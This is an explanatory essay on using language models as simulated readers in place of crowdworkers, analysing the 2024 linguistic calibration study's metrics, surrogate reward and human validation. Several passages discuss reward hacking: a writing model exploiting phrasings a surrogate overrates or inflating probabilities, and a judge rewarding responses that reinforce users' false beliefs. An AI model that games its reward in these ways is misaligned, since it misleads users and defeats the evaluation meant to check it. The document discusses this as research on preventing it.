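# Simulated Readers: Can Language Models Replace Crowdworkers in Measuring What People Believe After Reading a Text?

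## What it means to measure a text by its reader's forecasts

A simulated reader is a language model prompted to report what a person would believe, answer or decide after reading a text. Researchers use simulated readers to score a text by its effect on readers, in place of crowdworkers, who are recruited and paid online for short reading, labelling and survey tasks. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li et al., 2024) gives a medical example. A language model writes a clinical note about a patient, and a doctor who has read the note later has to judge which condition the patient has. The doctor assigns a probability of 20% to Condition A and 80% to Condition B, and chooses a treatment accordingly. These probabilities are the doctor's forecast. Once the true diagnosis is known, an evaluator can score the forecast against it and assign that score to the note.

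The doctor's probabilities are more useful than a best guess because the choice of treatment depends on them. If the doctor gives A a 20% chance and B an 80% chance, treating B is sensible unless leaving A untreated would do more than four times the harm of leaving B untreated. If a note flatly asserts B, and so brings the doctor to 100%, the doctor no longer has a reason to weigh those harms.

In training, Band and colleagues score a forecast by the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the true answer. Here the 80% forecast for B scores −0.22 if the patient has B and −1.61 if the patient has A. Suppose that B is the right diagnosis for 80% of patients with notes like this one. A doctor who always forecasts 80% for B then averages −0.50, compared with −0.93 for an overconfident doctor who always forecasts 99% and −0.69 for a noncommittal one who always forecasts 50%. Statisticians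 call such a rule strictly proper because only forecasting the true probabilities gives the best average score.

In symbols, the reader is a function f that takes a question x and a text z and returns a probability for every possible answer. Here, f(x, z) = [0.2, 0.8]. The text affects the score only through f, so the same note can score well with a doctor who takes "fairly sure" to mean 90% and badly with one who takes it to mean 60%. Replacing the doctor with a language model changes f. The score then reflects how that model reads the text, and it applies to people only as far as the two functions agree.

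### Three tasks that pass as reading

Studies ask f to do different things, all of which they call reading. Sometimes the reader only has to find a stated confidence and copy it, as when a note contains the words "I estimate an 80% chance of Condition B". Band and colleagues were interested in users who rely heavily on the model's knowledge, so they told both human and simulated readers to ignore what they already knew about the answer. They regard reading as "a simple extractive task" when a text lists the possible answers with a percentage for each. A person and a competent language model are unlikely to differ much on that task, but they could differ more when the wording is vaguer.

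How readers form their own beliefs after reading is harder to imitate. A doctor who has examined the patient may read "80%" and settle on 50%. A reader's belief depends on what they already knew, how much they trust the source, and what they remember. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of how much people learn from science news, therefore has its simulated reader answer some questions from background knowledge, read the article, form a short memory trace, and then answer again without the article.

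A belief update is a separate quantity, the difference between what a reader believes before and after reading. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people for their stance on topics such as universal basic income, showed them three Reddit comments, and asked again. A simulated reader can get the starting belief wrong, as well as the size or direction of the change. Strictly, f(x, z) would need a third input for the prior belief.

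If models closely agree with people on extraction, that is weak evidence that they form beliefs the way people do, and even weaker evidence that they update them the same way, because a reader can copy a figure of 80% from a page without being persuaded of it.

### Calibration

Forecasts are calibrated when the stated confidence matches how often the answers turn out right. In the standard example from *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), 80 of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. Confidence here is the probability the reader gives to the top answer, regardless of how the rest is divided among the other answers.

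Expected calibration error (ECE) turns the idea into a number. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of forecasts in bin m and n is the total. Suppose a reader answers ten questions. Five forecasts have a confidence of 0.9, and three of them are right, so accuracy is 0.6 and the gap is 0.3. The other five have a confidence of 0.6, and three of them are also right, so the gap is zero. Each bin holds half the forecasts, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15.

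A low ECE can mislead, even at the perfect score of zero. The reader in the example got six of ten answers right. If the reader had given 0.6 to every answer, the ECE would have been zero, but the forecasts would not have shown which answers to doubt. Band and colleagues raise this problem about a model whose confidences all collapse to its average accuracy. They check for it with a reliability diagram, which plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. The collapsed model appears as a single point, while a model with informative and calibrated confidences produces points along the diagonal.

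Small samples can also inflate ECE. In a bin of five forecasts at 0.9, the fraction of correct answers can be 0.8 or 1.0 but not 0.9, so even a perfectly calibrated reader shows a gap of at least 0.1. The human sample is usually smaller than the simulated one, so comparing their ECEs requires some care.

ECE compares forecasts with the truth, so a simulated reader can have a low ECE without forecasting as people do. Suppose a text describes certain answers as "likely", and 75% of these answers are right. A simulated reader that gives these answers a probability of 0.75 has an ECE of zero, but people who give them 0.6 have an ECE of 0.15. An evaluator who relied on the simulated reader would overrate the text.

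### Agreement with people

Checking a simulated reader thus requires a human reference, a set of human answers to the same questions about the same texts. Where the answers are categories, the usual measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by luck. Suppose that two raters mark 100 answers as correct or incorrect:

| | Second rater: correct | Second rater: incorrect | Total |
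|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: correct | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| First rater: incorrect | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

They agree on 85 of them. But raters who marked at random, at these same rates, would both choose "correct" for 0.60 × 0.55 = 33% of the answers and both choose "incorrect" for 0.40 × 0.45 = 18%. Chance alone yields 51%. With P_o for the observed agreement and P_e for the agreement expected by chance, kappa is

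κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e) = (0.85 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at chance level. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) uses a conventional scale from Landis and Koch, on which values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial". The same 85% agreement can give a much lower kappa. If both raters mark 90% of the answers correct, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to about 0.17, which counts as "slight" on that scale.

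For numerical answers such as confidences, researchers often report Pearson's correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Adding the same amount to every answer in one set doesn't change r. If people come away from three texts with confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and a simulated reader gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, then r is 1 although every simulated answer is too low. Han and colleagues, who compared 54 language models with human graders of question answering, give the example of a model that scores everything 0.3 points too low, which could reach a correlation of 0.95 with a kappa of only 0.45. Mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the differences, does reflect such an offset, and is 0.2 for the three texts.

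An MAE means little without a baseline. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested "digital twins", language models that receive a real person's answers to over 500 questions and then answer new questions as that person. They converted the error into an accuracy score by dividing it by the range of the answer scale and subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 where the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. If people's answers were spread evenly along a scale, always guessing the midpoint would score 0.75. The average correlation between the twins' answers and those of their humans was about 0.20.

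Because people also disagree with one another, the obvious comparison for a simulated reader is inter-annotator agreement, which measures how closely people agree on the same items. In the study by Han and colleagues, kappa between pairs of human graders averaged 0.801, so a model at 0.79 was about as close to a given grader as another grader would have been. Several models scored slightly higher than the human average, up to 0.813. Han and colleagues allow that such consistency may come from oversimplifying complex judgements as well as from reliability. A model that always returned the consensus answer would show the same pattern but would imitate any one person poorly.

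Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, argue that the usual statistics don't settle whether a model can replace a human annotator, because there is no established threshold for making that decision. Their test leaves out each human annotator in turn and compares how well the model and the omitted annotator match the remaining annotators. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators, after an allowance for its lower cost.

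All of these figures depend on what the researcher compares. Aggregate agreement means that averages or distributions match across a group, while individual agreement means that answers match person by person or item by item. If one person answers 2 and another 4, and their simulations answer 4 and 2, the averages match exactly, but the MAE is 2. Something similar happened with GPT-5-Mini, one of the models that Pohl and colleagues tested. On a five-point scale, its simulated stances after reading differed from the human ones by only 0.011 on average because errors in opposite directions cancelled, but the MAE was 0.82.

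Errors in individual simulated answers may not matter for an estimate of how a text moves a population, but they matter a great deal when each answer serves as the reward for one particular paragraph. Even a small average error can spoil a comparison between groups, as *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains. The paper cites a simulation in which model-made labels with 90% accuracy biased a regression estimate by roughly 30%. The risk arises when errors lean in opposite directions for different groups. An evaluator who ranks two writing models by their readers' forecasts would face it if the simulated reader were slightly too generous to one model's style.

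### Why researchers simulate readers

Band and colleagues paid crowdworkers $0.85 per task, which comes to $17 an hour at a conservative three minutes per task. An evaluation on a thousand questions is affordable at that rate, but training requires far more scores. Their training run had 1,500 steps of 512 paragraphs each, or 768,000 paragraphs in total, and every batch needed its scores before the next step could begin. At one paragraph per task, human readers would have cost about $650,000 and worked some 38,000 hours. For training, Band and colleagues therefore used a surrogate reader, a smaller model that they had trained to imitate the simulated reader and could query cheaply.

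Other reasons concern people whom researchers cannot or should not recruit. Hullman and colleagues mention hard-to-reach groups, questionnaires too long for human participants, and designs that would carry new ethical risks. Persuasion research can easily be unethical. Researchers should not, for example, pay crowdworkers to read a terrorist group's recruitment material to measure how many it persuades. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) describes realistic human experiments as often too expensive or "ethically infeasible", especially on harmful topics. Its example is an undisclosed persuasion study on the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, which raised severe ethical concerns even though it left out subjects such as criminal incitement.

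This last reason creates a problem, because if no one may run the experiment on people, no one can check directly whether the simulated targets respond as people would. Kowal and colleagues themselves note that it is widely disputed whether language models can stand in for human thinking.

Hullman and colleagues find two broad strategies for using simulated answers in current research. Some researchers show that a model matched people in one setting, then treat its answers as interchangeable with human ones in related settings. Others keep a human sample and use it to correct the simulated answers statistically. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) concludes that models are exploratory tools that researchers must check against people for each new hypothesis. Calderon and colleagues are more encouraging, finding that at least one model passed the test for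 replacing an annotator on nine of their ten datasets. But those were annotation tasks, and labelling an item is very different from changing one's mind about it. Whether simulated readers can replace people in measuring belief, or only supplement them, may well depend on whether the belief is a percentage copied from a page or an opinion shifted by an argument.

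## The simulated reader in the 2024 study of linguistic calibration

Band and colleagues worked at the copying end of that range. They wanted a language model to express its doubts in ordinary paragraphs, so they first had to define calibration for a paragraph. A 70% forecast of rain states one confidence, which anyone can check against the weather, but a paragraph contains many claims, some with a percentage, some with "I believe" and some with no hedge at all. They therefore checked the forecasts that someone makes after reading the paragraph.

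A language model that writes texts z is linguistically calibrated with respect to a reader f if the reader's forecasts f(x, z) on related questions x are calibrated over the whole distribution of questions, answers and texts. Whether a model is calibrated therefore depends on the reader as well as the model.

The definition doesn't specify how strict the calibration must be. Distribution calibration, the strictest version, covers the whole forecast. For example, among all the cases in which a reader gives 20% to A and 80% to B, A must be right in 20% and B in 80%. Confidence calibration, which ECE measures, covers only the answer the reader considers most likely.

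### Answering or abstaining

The study relies on a 2021 theorem by Shengjia Zhao and colleagues that links each version of calibration to a family of decisions. For confidence calibration, the decision is whether to answer a question or abstain. A right answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a loss of β, which is between 0 and 1.

If the loss from abstaining is β = 0.3, a reader who is 80% confident should answer, because the expected loss is 0.2, while a reader who is 60% confident should abstain, because answering has an expected loss of 0.4. The break-even confidence is 1 − β, here 0.7. If the reader's confidence is calibrated, no other cut-off does better on average, which is the theorem's "no regret" guarantee, and the reader can work out the average loss in advance. An overconfident reader has neither guarantee. If answers held with 80% confidence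 are right only 60% of the time, the average loss from answering is 0.4, and the reader should have abstained.

The doctor's decision is harder, because one mistake may do far more harm than the other. Confidence calibration pools the forecasts that favour A with those that favour B. Suppose half the forecasts give A an 80% chance and are right 70% of the time, while the other half give B an 80% chance and are right 90% of the time. The ECE is zero, but a doctor who weighs unequal harms will misjudge the risk in both cases. A low ECE therefore guarantees less than the medical example suggests. The doctor needs distribution calibration, which Band and colleagues concede is very difficult to achieve in practice.

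The guarantee also applies only to the reader whose forecasts are calibrated. If that reader is a language model, a person can't use the theorem to decide when to abstain.

### Three prompts

The simulated reader was Anthropic's Claude 2.0, and the writing model was Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta. Both were released in 2023 and are now several generations old. Since nobody has a large record of real decisions and the texts that informed them, Band and colleagues used quiz questions. Claude turned each question into a request of the form "Write a paragraph about …", so that Llama 2 would produce a paragraph instead of a short answer. The reader then received the paragraph and the original question, with an instruction to ignore its background knowledge. Otherwise, Claude could have answered many of the questions from memory, and a bad paragraph might have scored as well as a good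 one.

One question was about the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's barrel of apples. The fully trained model's paragraph gives a 75% chance to *Treasure Island*, 15% to *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% to *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% to some other book. It then describes the plot, with hedges such as "I believe" and "I am confident".

Claude is first prompted to extract every answer the paragraph gives to the question, which here should yield the three titles. It is then prompted for the probability of each answer according to the paragraph: 0.75, 0.15 and 0.05. The evaluator takes the most probable answer, *Treasure Island*, and uses a third prompt to have Claude judge, given the question, whether it means the same as the reference answer. It does, so this paragraph counts in the ECE as a correct answer with a confidence of 0.75.

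A paragraph about what Hiram Percy Maxim invented for guns gives a 50% probability to the Maxim gun and 25% each to the silencer and the machine gun. The right answer is the silencer, so the paragraph counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.5.

The third prompt is there because simple text matching would reject correct paraphrases. In one biomedical example, the reference answer is "human epidermal growth factor receptor 2" and the extracted answer is "HER2". Band and colleagues used the stronger Claude 3 Opus for this step on their two science datasets.

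For the apple barrel, answering the second prompt is close to copying a percentage from the paragraph, but some paragraphs don't give one. When asked about tanagers, for example, the model wrote that it believes a tanager is a type of bird. Claude then had to decide what probability "I believe" expresses, without any worked examples in the prompt. Band and colleagues considered this acceptable because the confidence statements relevant to the question are usually numerical.

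Two scoring conventions affect the results. If a paragraph contains no answer, it counts as wrong with a confidence of 1, the harshest possible score. If a model was never trained or prompted to hedge, the evaluator takes the first answer in its paragraph and sets the confidence to 1, so the model's ECE equals its error rate.

### Training against a surrogate

Band and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama 2 to include confidence statements in its writing. To make the training data, they sampled eight paragraphs for each of 10,000 requests and had Claude merge each set into one paragraph, with confidence statements that reflected how often each claim appeared. If six of the eight paragraphs named *Treasure Island*, the merged version might state this with about 75% confidence.

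The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes paragraphs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scores well. This stage used the surrogate reader, which had the same two parts as the simulated reader. A model with 3 billion parameters extracted the candidate answers, and another with 7 billion assigned a probability to each. Both learned from forecasts Claude had made on a separate pool of questions. Two models were necessary because an answer can be any string of words, so a single network would have no fixed list to spread its probabilities over.

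With f̃ for the surrogate's forecast, the reward for a paragraph is

R = log f̃(x, z)_y − λ × |1 − Σ f̃(x, z)_y′| + C

The first term is the log score for the true answer y. The sum in the second term runs over all extracted answers y′, and Band and colleagues set both λ and C to 5. If the surrogate reads the apple-barrel paragraph as above, the log score is −0.29. The three probabilities add up to 0.95, so the second term subtracts another 0.25, and the reward is 4.46. The Maxim paragraph gets a log score of −1.39 for its 25% on the silencer and a reward of 3.61, although its top answer is wrong. A paragraph that confidently named the Maxim gun and never mentioned the silencer would get the lowest log score the training code allows, about −9.21, and a reward of −4.21. So the writing model gets a much higher reward if it names plausible alternatives when it is uncertain.

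The second term, the normalisation penalty, is needed because the surrogate rates each answer separately, so its probabilities may not add up to 1. Without the penalty, the writing model could find wordings that led the surrogate to give 0.9 to each of three rival titles, and the log score would be an excellent −0.11 whichever title was right. With it, the surplus of 1.7 subtracts 8.5 from the score. The paper proves that any λ above 1 is enough. Inflating the total from 1 to some larger number Z can raise the expected log score by at most log Z, which is always smaller than Z − 1, so the penalty exceeds the gain.

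The writing model may also find loopholes that are harder to foresee, such as phrasings that the surrogate overrates. Raising a score without doing what it is supposed to measure is called reward hacking. To limit it, Band and colleagues discouraged the writing model from drifting from its fine-tuned starting point, with a standard penalty on the difference between the two models' output probabilities. They also added the constant C, which doesn't change which forecast is best but in their experience reduced reward hacking. To pick the final model, they took the five saved versions with the highest surrogate reward and chose the one with the lowest ECE according to Claude. This can expose phrasings on which the surrogate differs from Claude, but it can't detect cases where Claude itself reads a phrasing differently from people.

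*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes a sampling method to mitigate reward hacking. It includes a toy judge that predicts how much a user will like a response and gives a bonus to responses that reinforce the user's belief, even a false one. A model trained on such a judge's scores would learn to mislead. The reward in the linguistic calibration study has some protection against this because the true answer comes from the quiz, so text that makes the surrogate more confident of a wrong answer gets a lower score. One version of the method in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) lacks that protection. Its reward is a judge model's probability that an answer is correct, averaged over both orders of the options and then recalibrated. The judge has no access to the answer key, which makes training possible where no key exists, but the judge's factual mistakes then affect the reward.

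### Results with human and simulated readers

Band and colleagues mainly compared against a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained for factuality. This version was also trained with reinforcement learning, but its reward depended only on whether the paragraph gave the right answer. They tested on trivia (TriviaQA), questions from the quiz show Jeopardy, science exam questions (SciQ), biomedical questions written by experts (BioASQ) and short biographies of 500 people. All training questions came from TriviaQA.

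| Test | Reader | Factuality-trained: accuracy | Factuality-trained: ECE | Calibration-trained: accuracy | Calibration-trained: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Crowdworkers | 59.6% | 0.404 | 60.1% | 0.116 |
| TriviaQA | Simulated | 63.3% | 0.367 | 64.7% | 0.108 |
| Jeopardy | Simulated | 64.1% | 0.359 | 65.7% | 0.088 |
| SciQ | Simulated | 56.1% | 0.439 | 56.9% | 0.213 |
| BioASQ | Simulated | 38.0% | 0.620 | 38.9% | 0.342 |
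| Biographies | Simulated, claim by claim | 39.9% | 0.601 | 46.8% | 0.266 |

The calibration-trained model has a much lower ECE on every test, with similar or better accuracy. On TriviaQA, its ECE was even lower than that of GPT-4, a larger and more accurate model. When simply asked for a paragraph, GPT-4 reached an accuracy of 78% but had an ECE of 0.220.

Much of the gap to the factuality-trained model arises simply because the calibrated model hedges at all. Under the scoring convention, a model that never hedges has an ECE equal to its error rate, and the factuality-trained model's results with crowdworkers fit that pattern, with 40.4% of answers wrong and an ECE of 0.404. The fine-tuned model from before reinforcement learning is a more demanding comparison, with an ECE on TriviaQA of 0.166 for the simulated reader and 0.163 for crowdworkers. Reinforcement learning lowered this by 0.058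 for the simulated reader and 0.047 for crowdworkers. If the writing model had mainly learned to exploit quirks of the surrogate or of Claude, most of the gain should have disappeared with human readers. The human estimate is less certain, however, because it is based on about a thousand questions, compared with more than 11,000 for the simulated reader, and its 95% intervals overlap slightly (0.135 to 0.192 before reinforcement learning and 0.091 to 0.145 after).

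The absolute figures are less impressive on tasks further from trivia. On BioASQ, the ECE was 0.342, which means that confidence and accuracy still differed by 34 percentage points on average. A biomedical researcher who took the model's percentages at face value would be badly misled, though less so than by the factuality-trained model. The hedging models' higher accuracy on biographies also needs qualifying, because Band and colleagues attribute it to a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right.

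### One model in several roles

Only the first row of the table involves human readers. Claude was the reader in the others. During training, Claude also wrote the summaries from which Llama 2 learned to hedge, supplied the forecasts that the surrogate imitated, and selected the final version of the model. In the test, it extracted the answers, assigned the probabilities, and graded the answers for correctness. For the biographies, it also split the text into claims and checked them against Wikipedia passages.

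A consistent error by Claude can go undetected through all of these steps. Suppose Claude takes "fairly confident" to mean 90%, but people take it to mean 70%. Claude's summaries use the phrase for claims that appear in about 90% of the samples. The surrogate learns to read the phrase as 90%, and reinforcement learning rewards the writing model for using it where 90% is right. When Claude reads the test paragraphs, it again forecasts 90%, the answers are right 90% of the time, and the ECE is close to zero. People who read the same paragraphs would be underconfident by 20 points.

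The evaluation is only partly circular. On the quiz datasets, the people who compiled the questions supplied the true answers, so Claude could distort the accuracy only by misjudging whether two answers match. But there is no check outside Claude on how much confidence a phrase conveys. Even thousands more simulated readings couldn't provide one, because they would repeat the same convention. That check requires readers who had no part in the training, and they have to be human because the question is what people believe after reading a text.

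On TriviaQA the crowdworkers' ECE was 0.116, close to Claude's 0.108. This is good evidence that the calibration there was not an artefact of Claude's reading. The human sample was not entirely independent of Claude, because Band and colleagues dropped five crowdworkers whose agreement with it had fallen sharply, but this is a much smaller problem than having no human readers.

As far as reading is concerned, it is reasonable to extend this finding to Jeopardy, SciQ and BioASQ, because the same model wrote those paragraphs in the same style, and people and Claude have little room to disagree about what "a 70% likelihood" means. The case is weaker for the biographies, which no crowdworker read and which contain more verbal hedges. Claude used a published table of phrases to help convert these hedges into numbers. Band and colleagues left the question of how closely models and people agree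 on ambiguous expressions to future work.

### Later designs

Much of the later work does not use a simulated reader. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, object that confidence expressed in prose is hard to process and evaluate systematically. They trained models to put a score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, and rewarded them when the score matched the verdict of a fact-checking model with access to evidence. The reward is logarithmic, as in the linguistic calibration study, but it applies to the model's own score. A false sentence does not lower this part of the reward if its score is low. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) likewise trains a model to match its confidence in each claim to how often such claims are correct.

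*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state one answer and one confidence, and scores the confidence by its squared distance from the outcome. It describes listing and scoring every possible answer as generally impractical. The 2024 study's extraction step avoided that difficulty by considering only the answers that a paragraph mentions.

These methods avoid having to simulate people, and a number is enough for software that filters out doubtful sentences. However, they don't measure what a person would believe after reading. Someone may read a score of 7 out of 10 as a recommendation even if the score is perfectly calibrated.

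Other researchers have modified the simulated reader. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) replace the single probability with a distribution, because readers differ. If four readers take a sentence to mean 55%, 65%, 75% and 85%, the average is 70%, the same as if all four had said 70%, but a writer should know that the sentence is ambiguous. The method therefore records the spread as well as the average. However, it takes the readings for its list of hedging phrases from a panel of language models, so the spread shows how much models disagree. People may disagree more, or about different phrases. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) has a single model assign a probability to each hedged sentence, much like the second prompt above. It calls that model a reliable judge because stronger phrases consistently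 receive higher numbers. That shows that the order is right, but the numbers could all be too high.

Other work has also challenged the instruction to ignore background knowledge. *KnowledgeGain* draws its simulated readers from groups with different levels of prior knowledge, in the proportions found in a human sample. In *KnowSim*, Lee, Jin and colleagues (2026) give a simulated user an explicit map of what that user knows, including which facts depend on which others, and update it during the conversation. When they compared nine language models as assistants, which one did best depended on how much the user knew at the start. A simulated reader told to assume it knows nothing about the answer cannot reveal this difference.

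## How that study checked its simulated reader against crowdworkers

In the linguistic calibration study, Band and colleagues checked Claude's reading against people's in only one round of crowdwork, on TriviaQA. They used the crowdworkers' answers to calculate accuracy and ECE, including the human ECE of 0.116 for the calibration-trained model, and to measure how closely the answers matched Claude's on the same paragraphs. The ECEs from crowdworkers and Claude are close. The two sets of answers agree less closely on individual paragraphs, and parts of the study's design make that agreement hard to interpret.

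### The crowdworkers' task

Band and colleagues first gave 117 recruits one trivia question each, with three paragraphs, one from each of three writing models: the calibration-trained model, its fine-tuned version from before reinforcement learning, and the factuality-trained model. Only 32 people gave the expected responses. They took a second test of roughly an hour, and the researchers kept the 15 who did best. Both tests contained only examples that the researchers considered unambiguous. The main round covered a random sample of 1,008 test questions, again with three paragraphs each, and included some ambiguous wording.

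For each paragraph, a crowdworker saw the question and the correct answer, then gave the probability of the paragraph's most likely answer and marked whether that answer was correct. For the paragraph on Hiram Percy Maxim, which gives 50% to the Maxim gun and 25% to the silencer, the right responses would be 0.5 and "incorrect". The instructions were to read literally. The worked examples used only numerical confidences, to avoid suggesting how to turn a phrase like "I believe" into a number.

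Claude assigned its probabilities before any prompt mentioned the correct answer, but the crowdworkers knew the answer from the start, which could have influenced them. If a paragraph says that a composer was born in either Vienna or Salzburg, someone who knows that it was Salzburg may well treat Salzburg as the paragraph's top answer. That would raise the accuracy measured with crowdworkers, yet this accuracy was 3.5 to 4.6 percentage points lower than the accuracy measured with Claude for all three writing models. Perhaps the crowdworkers marked more strictly. The sample may also have contained harder questions than the full test set of 11,313, which would have lowered all three figures.

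Crowdworkers didn't report the rest of the forecast. ECE can be calculated without it, but the training reward depends on the probability of the true answer. For the Maxim paragraph, this is the 25% on the silencer, which no crowdworker had to give. By the crowdworkers' own marks, the top answer was wrong in about 40% of paragraphs, and in all of those the human study didn't check the probability that the reward depends on.

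Nearly three quarters of the recruits failed the first test, although its example was meant to be unambiguous. Many were probably careless or confused by an unusual task. But the 15 who remained were careful people who could read literally on request. The results describe readers like them, and we can learn little from them about someone who sees "75%" in a machine-written paragraph and privately believes 50%.

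### Agreement on correctness and on confidence

Band and colleagues measured how well crowdworkers agreed with each other and with Claude. For both comparisons, they report Cohen's kappa for the correctness marks and a correlation for the confidences.

| Writing model | Confidence: between crowdworkers | Confidence: crowdworkers and Claude | Correctness: between crowdworkers | Correctness: crowdworkers and Claude |
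|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration-trained | 0.886 | 0.626 | 0.850 | 0.739 |
| Fine-tuned only | 0.719 | 0.618 | 0.842 | 0.748 |
| Factuality-trained | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.741 |

Claude's agreement with a crowdworker on correctness is fairly close to that of a second crowdworker. About 60% of the answers were right, so we can estimate raw agreement from kappa. For the calibration-trained model, two crowdworkers disagreed on roughly one paragraph in 14, and a crowdworker and Claude disagreed on roughly one in eight. For the factuality-trained model, kappa is almost the same for both pairs.

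The gap is much wider on confidence. For the calibration-trained model, one crowdworker's readings account for 78% of the variation in another's confidences, while Claude's account for only 39%. These percentages are squared correlations, which give the share of variation that a straight-line prediction would account for. So when a text hedges, Claude is a noticeably worse stand-in for a person than another person is. The correlation between Claude's readings and a crowdworker's also limits how much human labour a simulated reader can save.

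The figures for agreement between crowdworkers are imprecise because they use only 5% of the samples, or about 50 paragraphs per writing model. For the calibration-trained model, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.81 to 0.93 around the crowdworkers' 0.886. That is well above Claude's 0.626, which is good evidence that people agree with one another more than with Claude. For the fine-tuned model, the interval around 0.719 is about 0.55 to 0.83, which includes Claude's 0.618, so the evidence is inconclusive.

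A correlation of 0.626 is unremarkable for comparisons between models and people, but it is more surprising on a task that mostly consists of copying percentages. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of language models that grade medical text, found correlations with expert scores between 0.40 and 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. Those experts and models were scoring quality, which leaves a lot of room for opinion.

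Verbal hedges probably explain some of the disagreement. Paragraphs with several percentages may also contribute, because the reader has to decide which one applies. For example, the calibration-trained model wrote a biography of the Formula One designer Rory Byrne, which was not part of the human study. It gives 75% to the claim that he was a chief designer for teams like Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% to the claim that he designed cars for teams like Williams, Benetton and Lotus. It isn't obvious what number a reader should write down when asked which team Byrne designed for.

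A third possibility is that some paragraphs never answer the question. The scoring convention gives them a confidence of 1, but a person might reasonably enter 0. Band and colleagues describe such paragraphs as rare and don't explain how crowdworkers handled them. Even a few such disagreements would lower the correlation a lot. Suppose a crowdworker and Claude agree exactly on 96 of 100 paragraphs, with confidences that average 0.7 and have a standard deviation of 0.2. If Claude's confidence counts as 1 on the other four and the crowdworker enters 0, the correlation is about 0.62.

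In that example, the mean absolute error (MAE) is 0.04. If the disagreement were spread over all the paragraphs, with the same standard deviation, a correlation of 0.62 would imply an MAE of about 0.14. A researcher could fix disagreement confined to one type of paragraph by handling that type differently. Disagreement spread over all of them would mean that Claude's reading of a typical paragraph is off by about 14 points, which is serious if each reading serves as training data. The published correlations fit either case, and an MAE would have helped to distinguish them.

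### The figure for text without hedges

In the confidence row for the factuality-trained model, Band and colleagues report a correlation of 0.993, which they use to justify their rule that a text without hedges has a confidence of 1. They describe it as the correlation between this fixed value and the confidences that people reported, over more than a thousand samples. But a correlation with a constant is undefined, because the formula divides by the standard deviation of each set of numbers, and the standard deviation of a constant is zero. The correlation of 1.000 between crowdworkers would also be undefined if they all entered 1 every time.

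The paper doesn't explain where the number comes from. It may be the average confidence people reported, or the share of paragraphs they gave a 1, and either would support the rule. The human ECE doesn't show which is correct. It is 0.404, exactly the error rate, which would happen if everyone had entered 1 or if the researchers had applied their rule to the human data.

The rule is plausible, since people who read "The classic book is *Treasure Island*" literally have no reason to enter anything below 1. But only the first two rows of the table involved any confidence to interpret, so 0.993 isn't evidence that Claude interprets confidence almost perfectly.

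### Removing crowdworkers who disagreed with Claude

During the main round, Band and colleagues checked the quality of each crowdworker's marks by comparing them with Claude's. Five of the 15 crowdworkers had scored perfectly on the hour-long test but then fell below a kappa of 0.40 with Claude. The researchers stopped working with them and deleted their labels. The human labels meant to test Claude therefore come only from people who agreed with it reasonably well.

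Excluding the five workers could have had a sizeable effect. If all 15 had done equal shares of the work, and the five had an average kappa of 0.35 with Claude and the others 0.74, the exclusion would have raised the overall figure from about 0.61 to 0.74. The real effect depends on how much work the five had done before they left, which the paper doesn't report.

There is still a good case for removing these workers. A worker with a kappa of 0.40 disagrees with Claude on about 28% of the paragraphs, on a task where the correct answer is in plain view. These people had just passed a long test without a mistake, so they were evidently able to do better. They were also paid a fixed fee per task, so they earned more per hour by hurrying. Careless labels would have made Claude look worse than it is, without showing anything about how people read.

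However, the tests contained only clear-cut examples, while the main round also included less clear ones. Someone who reads "I believe" or "possibly" differently from Claude could have passed both tests perfectly and then disagreed with Claude once such phrases appeared. A validation most needs to keep these people. Calderon and colleagues list several causes of disagreement among annotators, including untrained or unsuitable workers, unclear guidelines and inherently subjective tasks, and we can't tell from a low kappa with Claude which of these is responsible.

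The researchers could have separated carelessness from honest disagreement without using Claude. They could have mixed unambiguous paragraphs into the main round and dropped anyone who got those wrong. They could also have had several people label the same paragraphs and looked for workers whose labels matched nobody else's. Simplest of all, they could have published the results with and without the five workers.

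*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a later test for undesirable behaviour in AI systems, reported its validation more fully. It had six people judge whether responses broke a given rule, and compared their judgements with a model's on the same 90 items. Kappa was 0.71 between people and the model and 0.76 between pairs of people. The paper lists each person's agreement with the model separately, so readers can see whether one or two of them account for most of the disagreement.

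Excluding people who disagreed with Claude should, if anything, have raised the correlation on confidence, but it was still only 0.626, so the exclusion doesn't explain the weak agreement.

### A reader that is always too confident

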